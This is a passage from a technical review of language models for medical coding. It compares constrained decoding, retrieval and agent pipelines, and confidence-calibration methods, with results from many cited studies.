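Outdated codes can cause the same problem. If the doctor wrote only "stage 3" and the model writes N18.3, a coder can easily see that it should be N18.30. Under constrained decoding, the model has to add a digit, and if it adds a 1, the bill will include a detail the doctor never gave.

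Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yu counted how often this happens in medical coding. In a programming example from *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods* (2026), a model wrote a command with a setting that the software library didn't have. Constrained decoding limited the model to real settings, but its answer was still wrong.

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) tested models that write requests to online services, each of which accepts only a fixed set of addresses. Constrained decoding eliminated invented addresses in every test. When models had to write the whole request, it roughly tripled the average share of correct requests, but only to 28 percent. The rest were still wrong but no longer contained invented addresses, one of the easiest signs of an error.

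### Does blocking make models less accurate?

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking can't lower the probability of the right answer, provided that the answer is on the list. At each step, the software divides the probability of every allowed token by the total probability of all the allowed tokens. That total is never more than 1, so the division can't make anything smaller:

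new probability = old probability ÷ product of the allowed totals at each step

In the kidney example, the allowed digits have a total probability of 0.5, so dividing by 0.5 raises the probability of N18.31 from 0.15 to 0.30 and that of N18.32 from 0.25 to 0.50.

Their experiments used small open models on arithmetic and word puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the software allowed only four-letter answers. Ruling out impossible answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. The researchers attribute most earlier reports of harm to prompts that made models reason inside a rigid format. An automated coding system can avoid that by letting the model reason freely and restricting only the final codes.

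The proof doesn't answer the objection because, like micro-F1, it counts all wrong answers as equally bad. Blocking invalid codes could therefore raise a model's score and still leave the hospital with more undetected errors.

Results with longer lists are mixed. Xu and Bouyarmane had models sort customer requests into 150 categories. Constrained decoding raised the accuracy of the very small Qwen3 1.7B from 8.8 to 32.8 percent, but lowered the accuracy of the larger Gemma 3 12B from 87.6 to 83.0 percent. The researchers matched each unrestricted answer to similar names on the list, so an answer in slightly wrong words could still count as correct. This differs from the comparison in the proof, so the drop does not contradict it.

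### How a prefix tree distorts choices

Blocking can also change which valid code a model outputs. The software allows any token that can lead to a valid code, even if the model assigns a low probability to the rest of that code. A model can therefore generate a likely token that leaves only unlikely ways to complete the code.

*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that sells soccer gloves and used soccer shoes, but no new soccer shoes. A customer asks for soccer shoes. The model begins with "soccer" 60 percent of the time and "used" 40 percent. After "soccer", it gives "shoes" a probability of 90 percent and "gloves" 10 percent.

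| Product | Model's own probability | With a prefix tree |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer gloves | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |
| Used soccer shoes | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324 | 0.4 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.36 |

The model assigns the used shoes more than five times the probability of the gloves, yet the shop would recommend the gloves 60 percent of the time. This happens because once the model has written "soccer", the tree blocks "shoes" and allows only "gloves".

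Ideally, the software would scale up the probabilities of complete valid answers while keeping them in proportion. *GrammarRL* (2026) explains that this requires computing the total probability of all valid continuations, which is generally impractical.

Ye and colleagues correct the distortion by sometimes rejecting the result and trying again. They multiply the allowed totals from each step and accept the result with that probability. This is 1 × 0.1, or 10 percent, for the gloves and 1 × 1 × 0.9, or 90 percent, for the used shoes. The chance of drawing and accepting the product on a given try is then 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the gloves and 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.324 for the used shoes, which are the model's own probabilities.

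They tested this on six datasets in which a model had to link a name in a text to one of about six million Wikipedia pages. The table gives the average micro-F1 for two versions of the model, each trained on different data:

| Training data | Unrestricted | Prefix tree | Prefix tree with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 0.764 | 0.768 | 0.800 |
| AY2 | 0.751 | 0.776 | 0.789 |

Guaranteeing a valid page barely helped the BLINK version, where most of the gain came from correcting the distortion. It helped the AY2 version more. Unlike medical codes, page titles are made of meaningful words, so the effect on codes could be larger or smaller.

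ICD-10-CM may be prone to this problem because a code's first characters commit the model to a chapter. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) notes that related diseases can be in different chapters even when the rules require coders to report them together, as with E11.22 and N18.31. It gives the codes new identifiers so that related codes share their first steps. CPTCoder avoids the problem within a code by making each code a single token, so the model compares all 365 codes at once.

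### What the permitted list must contain

The proof by Nguyen and colleagues fails if the correct code isn't on the list of allowed codes. The model then cannot be right, but the software still makes it output a code from the list.

A tree built from the previous edition of ICD-10-CM would block every code added since, even if the right one was obvious from the record, and would still allow deleted codes. But the newest edition isn't always the right one. If a patient left the hospital on September 30, 2026, and a coder reaches the record in November, the system needs the old edition. Trees are quick to build, so a hospital can keep one for each edition and choose by the date of care.

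There may also be no code that applies. In one version of Born and colleagues' SNOMED CT tests, models had no way to decline, so constrained decoding would have assigned a real code to every uncodable phrase. The list of allowed outputs therefore needs an entry such as "no suitable code", which the system can treat as an abstention.

If a prefix tree offers the abstention entry only at the start, the model can no longer choose it after writing N18.3, even if the tree blocks the digit the model rates most likely to come next. Developers could make the entry available at every step, or stop the model when the tree blocks most of the next token's probability.

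CPTCoder's end marker lets the model return fewer codes, but a coder who sees a short list can't tell whether the report described only a few procedures or included one that the model couldn't code.

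## Does looking codes up reduce errors?

A model restricted to valid codes still relies on its training for what each code means. With retrieval, software searches the code set for entries that resemble the patient's condition, and the model chooses from the results using their descriptions. This almost eliminates invented codes. Its effect on wrong valid codes and missed codes varies much more, because the model can't choose a code that the search failed to find.

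### Extract, search, choose

Most systems work in three steps. A model picks out the phrases in the record that might need a code. A search program compares each phrase with the descriptions in the code set and returns the closest matches, called candidates. A model then reads the candidates, usually alongside the record, and chooses one.

The search usually compares meanings rather than spellings. A program called an embedding model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search treats two lists, a and b, as arrows and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

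similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Two arrows score 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. "High blood pressure" should therefore score well against "hypertension", although they share no words.

Each step can cause an error. Take the patient with type 2 diabetes, stage 3a kidney disease and long-term metformin:

| Step | What can go wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
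| Extract | The model skips metformin because it is a drug, not a disease | Z79.84 is missed |
| Search | The description of Z79.84 mentions oral hypoglycemic drugs but not metformin, so the search doesn't return it | Z79.84 is missed, or a wrong valid code takes its place |
| Choose | The search returns N18.30, N18.31 and N18.32, and the model picks N18.32 | Wrong valid code |

A failed search is especially serious because a model can't make up for it with better judgment at the last step. The same limit applied when Yuan and colleagues let models choose among related codes.

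When the search fails to return the right code, recall always falls, but precision falls only if the model picks a code anyway. Suppose the search returns the right code for 60 of 100 phrases, and the model chooses correctly for 54 of those. If the model also picks a code for each of the other 40 phrases, 46 of its 100 codes are wrong. If it declines those 40, only six of its 60 codes are wrong. Recall is the same in both cases because the model finds 54 right codes.

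Retrieval can score perfectly when the search is easy. Kwan (2024), in *Large language models are good medical coders, if provided with tools*, tested a search-and-rank system on 100 descriptions of single diagnoses. It coded all 100 correctly, while GPT-3.5 alone got 6 percent right. But one description began "Salter-Harris Type II physeal fracture of lower end of humerus", which is the official wording for the code, and doctors' notes rarely match the code book so closely.

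### Almost no invented codes, but lower accuracy

Born and colleagues tried retrieval on the hospital discharge summaries they had used to test models' memory of SNOMED CT. The model first extracted phrases without coding them. A program then compared each phrase with the official names of SNOMED CT concepts and returned the five closest. The model had to choose one of the five, or write a row of zeros if none was suitable.

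The table compares this with the earlier version of the task, in which models also picked their own phrases but supplied the codes from memory. Each cell gives the figure without retrieval, then the figure with it.

| Model | Codes that don't exist | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.6% → 0% | 72.3% → 15.6% | 45.0% → 23.3% | 55.4% → 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% → 0.003% | 68.5% → 20.4% | 55.3% → 25.5% | 61.2% → 22.6% |
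| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% → 0.003% | 72.2% → 19.6% | 31.8% → 25.2% | 44.1% → 22.1% |

The 0.003 percent is one invented code from each Claude model. Opus produced one for "leptomeningeal enhancement", a finding on a brain scan, and Sonnet for "foot drop". Both codes broke SNOMED CT's formatting rules, so the models may have miscopied a candidate code. Outdated codes also fell, from more than 4 percent of distinct codes to less than 1 percent.

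The loss of accuracy was much larger than the gain from removing invented codes. Precision fell further than recall, although Born and colleagues describe the problem as one of recall. For Claude Opus 4.6, precision dropped by 48 points and recall by 30. If the models had written zeros whenever the right code was absent, precision should have fallen less, unless the researchers counted the zeros as wrong answers. The models probably often chose an unsuitable candidate instead of writing zeros.

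Much of the loss is probably due to the design of the search, which gave the model only five candidates. That is very few for SNOMED CT, which can have several concepts for nearly the same thing, such as one code for measuring the anion gap and another for measuring it in blood serum. The researchers chose five to keep the model focused on the most relevant candidates, and say they weren't trying to get the best possible retrieval.

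The program also searched for each phrase without the sentence around it, and only among full official names. An abbreviation such as "AnGap" contains little text for that kind of search to match. The embedding model was probably also a weakness. In describing their method, Born and colleagues name a small OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small, and say the lists had 512 numbers, but they name the larger version in an appendix. They don't report how often the right code was among the five candidates, so nobody can tell how much of the loss came from the search and how much from the model's choices.

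The reference codes are a less convincing explanation for the fall. Born and colleagues' commercial system had relabeled the summaries, and some of its choices are debatable. In one summary, it changed the label for "AnGap" from the general code for an anion gap measurement to the code for the serum measurement. A model that chose the general code from its list would be marked wrong. But the researchers used the same labels to score the models without retrieval, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 61.2 percent. The labels could explain the fall only if scoring against them penalized retrieved codes more than remembered ones.

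Two other measures in the same paper rose with retrieval. The first takes the characters in the summary that either the model or the reference assigned to a concept, and calculates the share that both assigned to it. For Claude Opus 4.6, this rose from 9.0 to 14.6 percent. The second version gives partial credit for concepts with similar meanings, and it rose from 27.3 to 45.4 percent. Many of the wrong codes may therefore have been close to the right ones. The researchers don't explain why these measures rose while F1 fell, so it is hard to say how much worse the coding became.

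Choosing from a list doesn't have to reduce accuracy this much. KIRI, a dictionary-based program that won an earlier competition on these summaries, produced no made-up codes and reached an F1 of 77.6 percent. But the researchers had retrained it on 204 of the relabeled summaries, an advantage the language models didn't have.

### An easier search in primary care

de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, had much better results with ICPC-2, a code set for family doctors and other primary care. They took 437 phrases that people had typed into an ICPC-2 search engine in Brazilian Portuguese. For each phrase, they gave 33 models between 10 and 200 search results and asked for the best code.

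Invalid codes became very rare for most models, and 28 of the 33 passed an F1 of 0.8. A program that always took the first search result, without a language model, would have scored 0.804. The best model, GPT-4.5, reached 0.874, only 0.07 higher. The five models that stayed below 0.8 all had seven billion parameters or fewer, and did worse than the first search result.

This task was easier than Born and colleagues' for three reasons. Each phrase was already a search query, so nothing had to be extracted. ICPC-2 has only about 1,300 categories, while SNOMED CT has hundreds of thousands of concepts. The search also covered a thesaurus of 73,563 expressions, more than 50 per category on average, including slang and abbreviations. For "dor coluna" (spine pain), most of the top results were different expressions for the same code, L02, so the search had several chances to find it.

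The scoring was also lenient. Some phrases had more than one acceptable code, and a missing answer counted against a model only if a correct code was among the search results. A model that gave no code after a failed search was therefore not penalized. Most models still tended to pick a code when none of the results was suitable, which made their recall higher than their precision.

de Almeida and colleagues estimate that a perfect search would have raised scores by about four points at most. They calculated this by leaving out the phrases for which the search had found no right code. The small gain shows how rarely the search failed on these short phrases, and it says little about how a search would perform on a long hospital record.

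### Searching past cases

Doctors often use different words from those in a code's official description. One way to handle this is to search records that people have already coded. Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* describes such a method, "lookup-before-coding", from some of the researchers who had earlier tested GPT-4's memory of codes. The model first describes the diagnosis in plain language, then receives similar past cases and uses them to choose a code.

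The study appeared in *NEJM AI*. According to AJMC (2025), a health policy journal's news site, models that used the lookup assigned ICD codes more accurately than doctors did, and than models without the lookup. Small open models came close to large commercial ones, which would matter to a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers. However, doctors are an easier standard to beat than professional coders, and a system that learns from past cases may repeat the hospital's mistakes in coding them.

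Small models don't always benefit. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* tested several models that can run on a laptop, adding extracts from the ICD-10-CM list to their prompts. Some found codes they had missed before, such as those for shortness of breath and acute low back pain. But DeepSeek-R1 8B did much worse, often leaving the code blank or writing something that wasn't an ICD code. Llama 3.2 tried to add diagnoses that the doctor hadn't made, and Mistral attached an improper seventh character to the code for acute kidney injury.

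These models could still invent codes because nothing required them to choose from the extracts. The researchers also suspect that the long prompts kept the models from separating the instructions, the doctor's note and the code list. The test had only five fictional notes, so it can show that these failures happen but not how often.

Some systems fall back on the model's memory when the search does badly. *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models* describes a German system in which a model first writes a code and a search then finds ten candidates to correct it. If the best candidate has a similarity below 0.9, the system keeps the original code. This prevents a poor search from replacing a correct code, but the system can also keep an invented code when the phrase is unusual, which may be when the model's memory is least reliable. Sending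 those cases to a person would avoid this but would take more work.

### Where a pipeline loses codes

Professional coders start with the Alphabetical Index rather than with code descriptions. Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025), in *Code Like Humans*, built a system that copies this routine in four steps:

1. A model extracts short passages that might justify a code, and a search finds ten index terms for each.
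2. The model chooses the best terms, which lead to candidate codes.
3. The model checks the candidates against the record and the official guidelines for the relevant chapters.
4. The model applies the notes in the Tabular List, removes conflicting codes and puts the rest in order.

The researchers tested it on MIMIC-III records that coders had recoded. The largest version, which had to consider only about 1,000 codes, gave these results after each step:

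| After step | Recall | Precision | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 2. Choose index terms | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 3. Check the candidates | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 4. Reconcile | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The later steps mostly removed wrong codes, and did so fairly well. But the first step had already lost 38 of every 100 reference codes, and the other three lost only 15 more. Improving the model's final choices would therefore do little to recover most of the missed codes.

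Motzfeldt and colleagues tested whether extraction or search was responsible by replacing the model's passages with ones that experts had marked as evidence for a code. In the chapters on tumors, injuries and external causes (the circumstances of an accident or injury), the search still missed many of the right index terms. In the chapters on mental disorders, eye conditions and Z codes, the experts' passages worked much better than the model's, which suggests extraction was responsible there.

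Many of the passages the model overlooked did not state a current disease. They included "quit smoking", "Hx of CVA" (a history of stroke), "DNR" (do not resuscitate) and the names of drugs such as warfarin. The model also tended to overlook depression and anxiety. A model looking for diagnoses may miss a drug even when the drug needs its own code, as metformin does.

Returning more candidates makes it more likely that the right code is among them, but it also makes the choice harder. With a mid-sized model, micro-F1 fell from 0.38 to 0.32 when the system had to consider all 70,000 or so ICD-10-CM codes instead of 1,000. In another experiment, accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added more wrong codes that were similar to the right ones. Including official guidelines in the prompt reduced the loss, as did letting the model reason before it answered instead of restricting its output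 to the candidates from the first token.

How many candidates a model can handle depends partly on its size. In the primary care test, the larger models scored about the same with 10 candidates as with 100. One very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, dropped from 0.51 to 0.13.

### Agents that use the code books

A pipeline follows the same steps for every record, while an agent is a model that can choose its next step based on what it has found. Yock and colleagues gave six models tools for searching the Alphabetical Index, the tables of drugs and tumors, and the index of external causes. The models could also browse the codes under a heading, read a code's full entry in the Tabular List, and look up the official guidelines. The software rejected any code that had not appeared in an earlier search, so an agent could not submit an invented one.

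One record described a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen. A scan showed inflammation of the appendix and nearby bowel, and the doctor's final diagnosis was "colitis vs. acute uncomplicated appendicitis". Claude Opus 4.6 looked up both conditions in the index and browsed the appendicitis codes for one that excluded peritonitis, a dangerous infection that can follow. It then checked the guidelines, which require coders to treat an inpatient's uncertain diagnosis as if the doctor had confirmed it. It correctly assigned both codes after 14 tool calls and 80 seconds.

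It also added a code for sleep apnea, which the record listed in the patient's medical history. The reference codes didn't include sleep apnea, so the addition counted as an error, but Yock and colleagues call it defensible. Looking up the code doesn't show whether the condition mattered during this stay, and human coders also disagree about that.

The researchers compared three models with and without the tools on 150 discharge summaries. They called a code rare if it appeared no more than 100 times in the hospital data that they used to train a conventional classifier, and common if it appeared more than 1,000 times. These are the micro-F1 scores without and with tools:

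| Model | Rare codes | Uncommon codes | Common codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.182 → 0.354 | 0.285 → 0.425 | 0.498 → 0.577 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.153 → 0.281 | 0.314 → 0.364 | 0.566 → 0.546 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.134 → 0.304 | 0.288 → 0.357 | 0.513 → 0.554 |

The tools roughly doubled the scores on rare codes but made little difference to the scores on common ones. This would make sense if models remember common codes fairly well and need to look up rare ones.

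Some of the gain on rare codes may have come from blocking invented codes. The researchers sorted each wrong code by how often it appeared in the training data. An invented code never appears there, so it would count as a wrong rare code unless they removed such codes first. The share of Claude Opus 4.6's rare codes that were right rose from 12.7 percent without tools to 31.7 percent with them. But recall also rose, from 32.2 to 39.9 percent. Blocking wrong codes can't raise recall, so the tools must also have helped the model find some right codes.

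### Looking up a code and still getting it wrong

Even with the tools, only 36 to 56 percent of the codes that the six models submitted were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. On average, its searches returned about 450 codes per record. It submitted about 12 of them, and about seven were correct.

Yock and colleagues conclude that selecting codes is the hard part. The models had read the Tabular List entries for most of the wrong injury and external cause codes they assigned. An entry can show that a code is too general or conflicts with another, but not whether the patient's record supports it. The models that made the most tool calls per correct code were also the least precise.

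*LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap between the share of codes that exist and the share that are correct. In this system, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposes codes, a program looks them up in a table, and GPT-5 reviews them using the lookup results. On MIMIC-IV records, 99.86 percent of the ICD-10 codes were in the table, but in a test on 500 records, 38 percent of the codes matched the reference codes, and F1 was 41 percent.

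The 99.86 percent figure may also be too high. The table has 192,214 entries for ICD-10-CM, which has only about 75,000 reportable codes, so the table probably also contains duplicates or headings such as N18.3.

Ghaffari and colleagues compared the full process with a single request to GPT-5 on 250 of the records. Lookup and review raised recall from 41.3 to 48.0 percent but lowered precision from 44.8 to 36.1 percent, and the difference in F1 was not statistically significant. They didn't test lookup without review, so its separate effect is unknown. A program that confirms a code exists after the model has chosen it offers no alternatives, unlike a search that supplies candidates.

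### Codes that no search returned

Missed codes had a different cause. Yock and colleagues also tested the agents on 153 records with injury or external cause codes. These codes often come in groups. A patient who breaks a wrist in a fall may need one code for the fracture, another for the fall and a third for where it happened. The table shows how many of the missed codes never appeared in the agents' searches.

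| Type of missed code | Never found |
|---|---|
| Injury or poisoning | 66% |
| How the injury happened | 86% |
| Where it happened | 83% |

The models rarely used the index of external causes. The guidelines call for a code for the place of an accident even when nothing in the doctor's note draws attention to it, so the notes may not have prompted the models to look it up. Once an agent had found the basic code, it could usually complete it. At most 3 percent of the missed codes came from a mistake in the final character, which distinguishes a first treatment from a later one.

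Tools still helped on these records. Claude Opus 4.6's F1 on the common injury and external cause codes rose from 0.05 to 0.28, mainly because it almost never assigned them without tools. Some models also relied on the instruction to assign the whole group of codes. When the researchers removed it in a smaller test, GPT-5.2's score on the common codes fell from 0.32 to 0.09, while Claude Opus 4.6's barely changed.

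Code Like Humans, which follows fixed steps, did far worse on injury and external cause codes, scoring between 0.01 and 0.03 when Yock and colleagues ran it with Claude Opus 4.6. Yet on the 150 general records, it beat the same model working as an agent, with 0.56 against 0.35 on rare codes and smaller leads on the others. Freedom to choose the next search seems to help when one code requires another, but a fixed routine may be better at covering everything else. Although PLM-ICD, a conventional classifier, does no searching, it scored best on common codes in the general records and on common injury and external cause codes.

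Combining the two approaches didn't reliably help. When agents could see PLM-ICD's suggestions, GPT-5.2 improved on rare codes but Claude Opus 4.6 got worse. Without the suggestions, Claude searched the index about 35 times per record and found 59 percent of the rare codes. With them, it spent more of its effort checking the suggested codes and less searching for others.

In all six models, correct codes tended to turn up earlier in the agent's searches than incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect code from a model's submissions, the correct code appeared earlier in the session about 60 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Agents may look up the main diagnoses first, and these are probably the easiest to code. Yock and colleagues suggest using the order to filter out wrong codes. The difference is too small to show whether any single code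 is right, but it could help a human coder choose which ones to check first.

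## Does a model's confidence separate right codes from wrong ones?

A coder who checks a model's output needs to know which codes to review first. The order in which an agent finds its codes is a weak guide. A confidence score for each code could be a better one, but a score that is useful for ranking codes can still misstate the probability that a code is correct.

Confidence scores can rank codes well and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. If a model gives every right code a confidence of 99 percent and every wrong code 97 percent, the ranking is perfect, but anyone who takes the 97 percent literally will accept errors. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and gives every code a confidence of 70 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone find the mistakes.

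### Measuring calibration and ranking

Take a model that returns 100 codes and uses only two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Codes | Right codes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) describes the standard method, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and weights each bin by its size:

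ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |average confidence − accuracy|

For this model, that gives:

0.6 × |0.95 − 0.80| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.55| = 0.11

Its confidence is therefore off by 11 percentage points on average.

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of right codes accepted against the share of wrong codes accepted as a reviewer lowers the confidence cutoff. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right code has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, one no better than chance scores 0.5, and this model's ranking scores 0.64.

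If the model had reported 80 and 55 percent confidence instead of 95 and 60, its ECE would be zero, but its AUROC would still be 0.64. A coder could better estimate how many codes were wrong but would be no better able to identify them.

ECE can also hide calibration errors, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in a wide bin can cancel out (Ullah, Zhang and colleagues, *Labels in Extremes*, 2024). Some researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The score depends on both calibration and ranking, and lower is better.

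### Thousands of absent codes

A classifier gives a probability to every code on its list, and almost all of those codes are absent from any one record. A program can therefore look almost perfectly calibrated without ever assigning a code. If the list has 10,000 codes and the record supports 12, a program that gives every code a probability of zero has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0012.

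Ullah and colleagues found the same problem in Eurlex, a collection of European Union legal documents. One classifier's calibration error was 0.05 across all labels but 9.25 across only the five highest-scoring labels for each document. These figures must be percentages, because five gaps between probabilities can't add up to more than 5. The researchers recommend measuring calibration only on the top few labels.

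Gomes, Coutinho and Martins (2024), in *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings*, calculated the error separately for each of 3,681 ICD-9 codes in MIMIC-III discharge summaries and then averaged the results. The table compares their simplest classifier with the one that had the lowest average error:

| Classifier | All codes | Rarest tenth | Most common tenth |
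|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the first 512 tokens | 0.0022 | 0.0001 | 0.0152 |
| Reads up to 8,192 tokens and uses synonyms for each code | 0.0014 | 0.0002 | 0.0068 |

Rare codes appear to be the best calibrated mainly because they are nearly always absent. The simple classifier had the lower calibration error on them, although it was much worse at coding. Its macro-F1, which weights rare and common codes equally, was 0.11, compared with 0.28 for the other classifier.

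The summaries have about 15 codes each, so giving every code a probability of zero would produce an average error of about 0.004. The better classifier's error of 0.0014 is roughly a third of that, which is a real improvement but less impressive than 0.0014 looks on its own. When the researchers kept only the 50 most common codes, the same type of classifier had an error of 0.027, about 19 times higher, largely because a smaller share of the codes was absent from each summary.

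Good calibration is especially useful for estimating how often each code occurs. If 100 patients each have a 30 percent chance of having diabetes, about 30 of them probably have it, but a program that counts only probabilities above 50 percent will find none. Gomes and colleagues found that, with the better classifier they tested, adding up the probabilities estimated each code's frequency with an average error of 0.0007, compared with 0.0012 for counting the returned codes.

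Even if every code is well calibrated on its own, the codes a model returns may not be. Ullah and colleagues give an example with two equally common kinds of record and two labels:

| Record | Label A: model's probability | Label A: true probability | Label B: model's probability | Label B: true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

The model always gives label A 70 percent confidence, and A is correct 70 percent of the time on average, so the model's confidence in A is well calibrated. But if the model returns only its most likely label, it returns B for record 1 and A for record 2. When it returns A, it is 70 percent confident but right only 60 percent of the time.

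### Probabilities from inside the model

A classifier produces a probability for each code, whereas a language model produces one for each token. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) combines the probabilities of a phrase's n tokens into a single score by taking their geometric mean, which is the nth root of their product.

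Scoring a code by the geometric mean of its token probabilities could hide the doubt that matters most. Suppose a model writes N18.31 in four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 1.00 and 0.40, and the last token gives the stage of the kidney disease. The product is 0.39, but the geometric mean is 0.79. The geometric mean keeps long codes from scoring low just because they have more tokens, but it also lets the high probabilities of the first three tokens offset the low probability of the last.

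Constrained decoding can also inflate token probabilities. In the earlier kidney example, blocking the invented code N18.33 raised the probability of the wrong code N18.32 from 25 to 50 percent, although the evidence for it in the record had not changed. A system that uses token probabilities as confidence should also save the probabilities from before blocking.

Shrestha and Kim found that calibration varied with the type of document. They had GPT-4.1 pick out medical terms from 1,000 American drug labels, and it was mostly underconfident. Its ECE ranged from 0.022 for side effects to 0.211 for use in children. On 100 chest X-ray reports, both GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick were overconfident, especially about findings that the radiologist had described as uncertain:

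| Type of term | GPT-4.1 ECE | Llama 4 Maverick ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the body | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Finding definitely present | 0.123 | 0.063 |
| Finding definitely absent | 0.115 | 0.048 |
| Finding uncertain | 0.528 | 0.407 |

Only 31 percent of the findings that GPT-4.1 labeled as uncertain matched the physicians' labels. This could matter for coding because the rules for uncertain diagnoses differ between inpatients and outpatients.

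The reversal between drug labels and X-ray reports may partly reflect how the researchers scored the answers. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged the answers for drug labels, while physicians had labeled the X-ray reports. A lenient judge would make a model look underconfident. But the scoring method can't explain the differences between types of finding, or between the two models, on the same X-ray reports.

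Many users can't calculate these scores because some models don't give them token probabilities. Shrestha and Kim note that this was true of the GPT-5 family and Claude Opus 4.6.

### CPTCoder's confidence formula

CPTCoder, the system that writes each CPT code as a single token, uses token probabilities to score each code. It generates several candidate lists of codes for a report. For each list, it multiplies the probabilities of the code tokens, then divides by the total for all the lists so that the weights add up to 1. The formula for a code's confidence is:

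confidence in a code = sum of the weights of the candidate lists that contain it

Suppose a report describes a two-view chest X-ray (71046) and ultrasound guidance for a needle (76942), and the system generates three candidates:

| Candidate list | Probabilities of the code tokens | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 71046, 76942 | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 71046 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 71045, 76942 | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.10 |

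The products already add up to 1, so they are also the weights. Confidence in 71046 is 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90. For 76942 it is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, and for 71045, a one-view chest X-ray, it is 0.10.

Wang and colleagues recommend these scores for ranking codes and choosing which to review, but warn against treating them as fully calibrated probabilities. One reason for caution is that the weights only compare the candidates with each other. If all three lists contained 71046, its confidence would be 100 percent, even if the model had originally given each list a low probability.

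The published formula also leaves out the probability of the end marker, which favors short lists. Suppose the model had only a 10 percent chance of stopping after one code and always stopped after two. The list containing only 71046 would then be unlikely, yet the formula gives it the largest weight. Including the probabilities of stopping and continuing would raise the confidence in 76942 from 40 to 86 percent.

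### Agreement across repeated answers

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question several times. If it returns N18.31 in eight of ten answers, its confidence is 80 percent. This works without token probabilities, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, reduce the computation by asking the model each question in a calibration set only twice. A single match between two answers is weak evidence, so the method uses the match rate across many questions with similar token-based scores. If 200 questions have a score near 0.9, and the second answer matches the first for 140 of them, a new answer with that score gets a confidence of 70 percent. The model needs to answer each new question only once.

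This method needs no correct answers, but it measures consistency rather than accuracy. The researchers show that the error in the resulting confidence is at most the sum of two gaps:

|accuracy − confidence| ≤ |consistency − confidence| + |accuracy − consistency|

Their method reduces the first gap on the right-hand side, but not the second. Across 36 combinations of models and tests in mathematics and general knowledge, consistent answers tended to be right. Consistency may be a weaker sign of correctness in medical coding, because a model that learned N18.3 as the code for stage 3 kidney disease could return that outdated code every time.

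*Agreement Is Not Quality*, a study in which models labeled teachers' messages using a set of 72 codes, shows that a model can be consistent with itself and still often disagree with people. When the researchers ran four of the models again, each gave exactly the same codes for 71 to 99 percent of messages. The five main models exactly matched a human coder's list for only 14 to 18 percent. The researchers had chosen settings that minimize randomness, which would make the models' answers more consistent than usual.

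Agreement between different models was more informative. Human coders also assigned a code 12 percent of the time when only one of five models assigned it, and 63 percent of the time when all five did.

Some systems use repeated answers only to choose a code. The system in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which assigns codes to jobs, takes a majority vote of five answers. A 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote produce the same output, although the size of the majority could help a reviewer decide which codes to check.

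### Confidence stated in words

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, 12 older models averaged 76.1 percent confidence when they were right and 74.4 percent when they were wrong. Overconfidence was common but not universal. GPT-4 averaged 84 percent confidence and answered 66 percent of questions correctly, while GPT-4o averaged 63 percent confidence and answered 74 percent correctly.

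Small models' stated confidence can be especially uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they were right.

Token probabilities, where available, are often a better measure of confidence than what the model states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the two on 2,487 American medical exam questions. Every model had a better (lower) Brier score with token probabilities, though for GPT-4o the score was only 0.09, against 0.10 with stated confidence.

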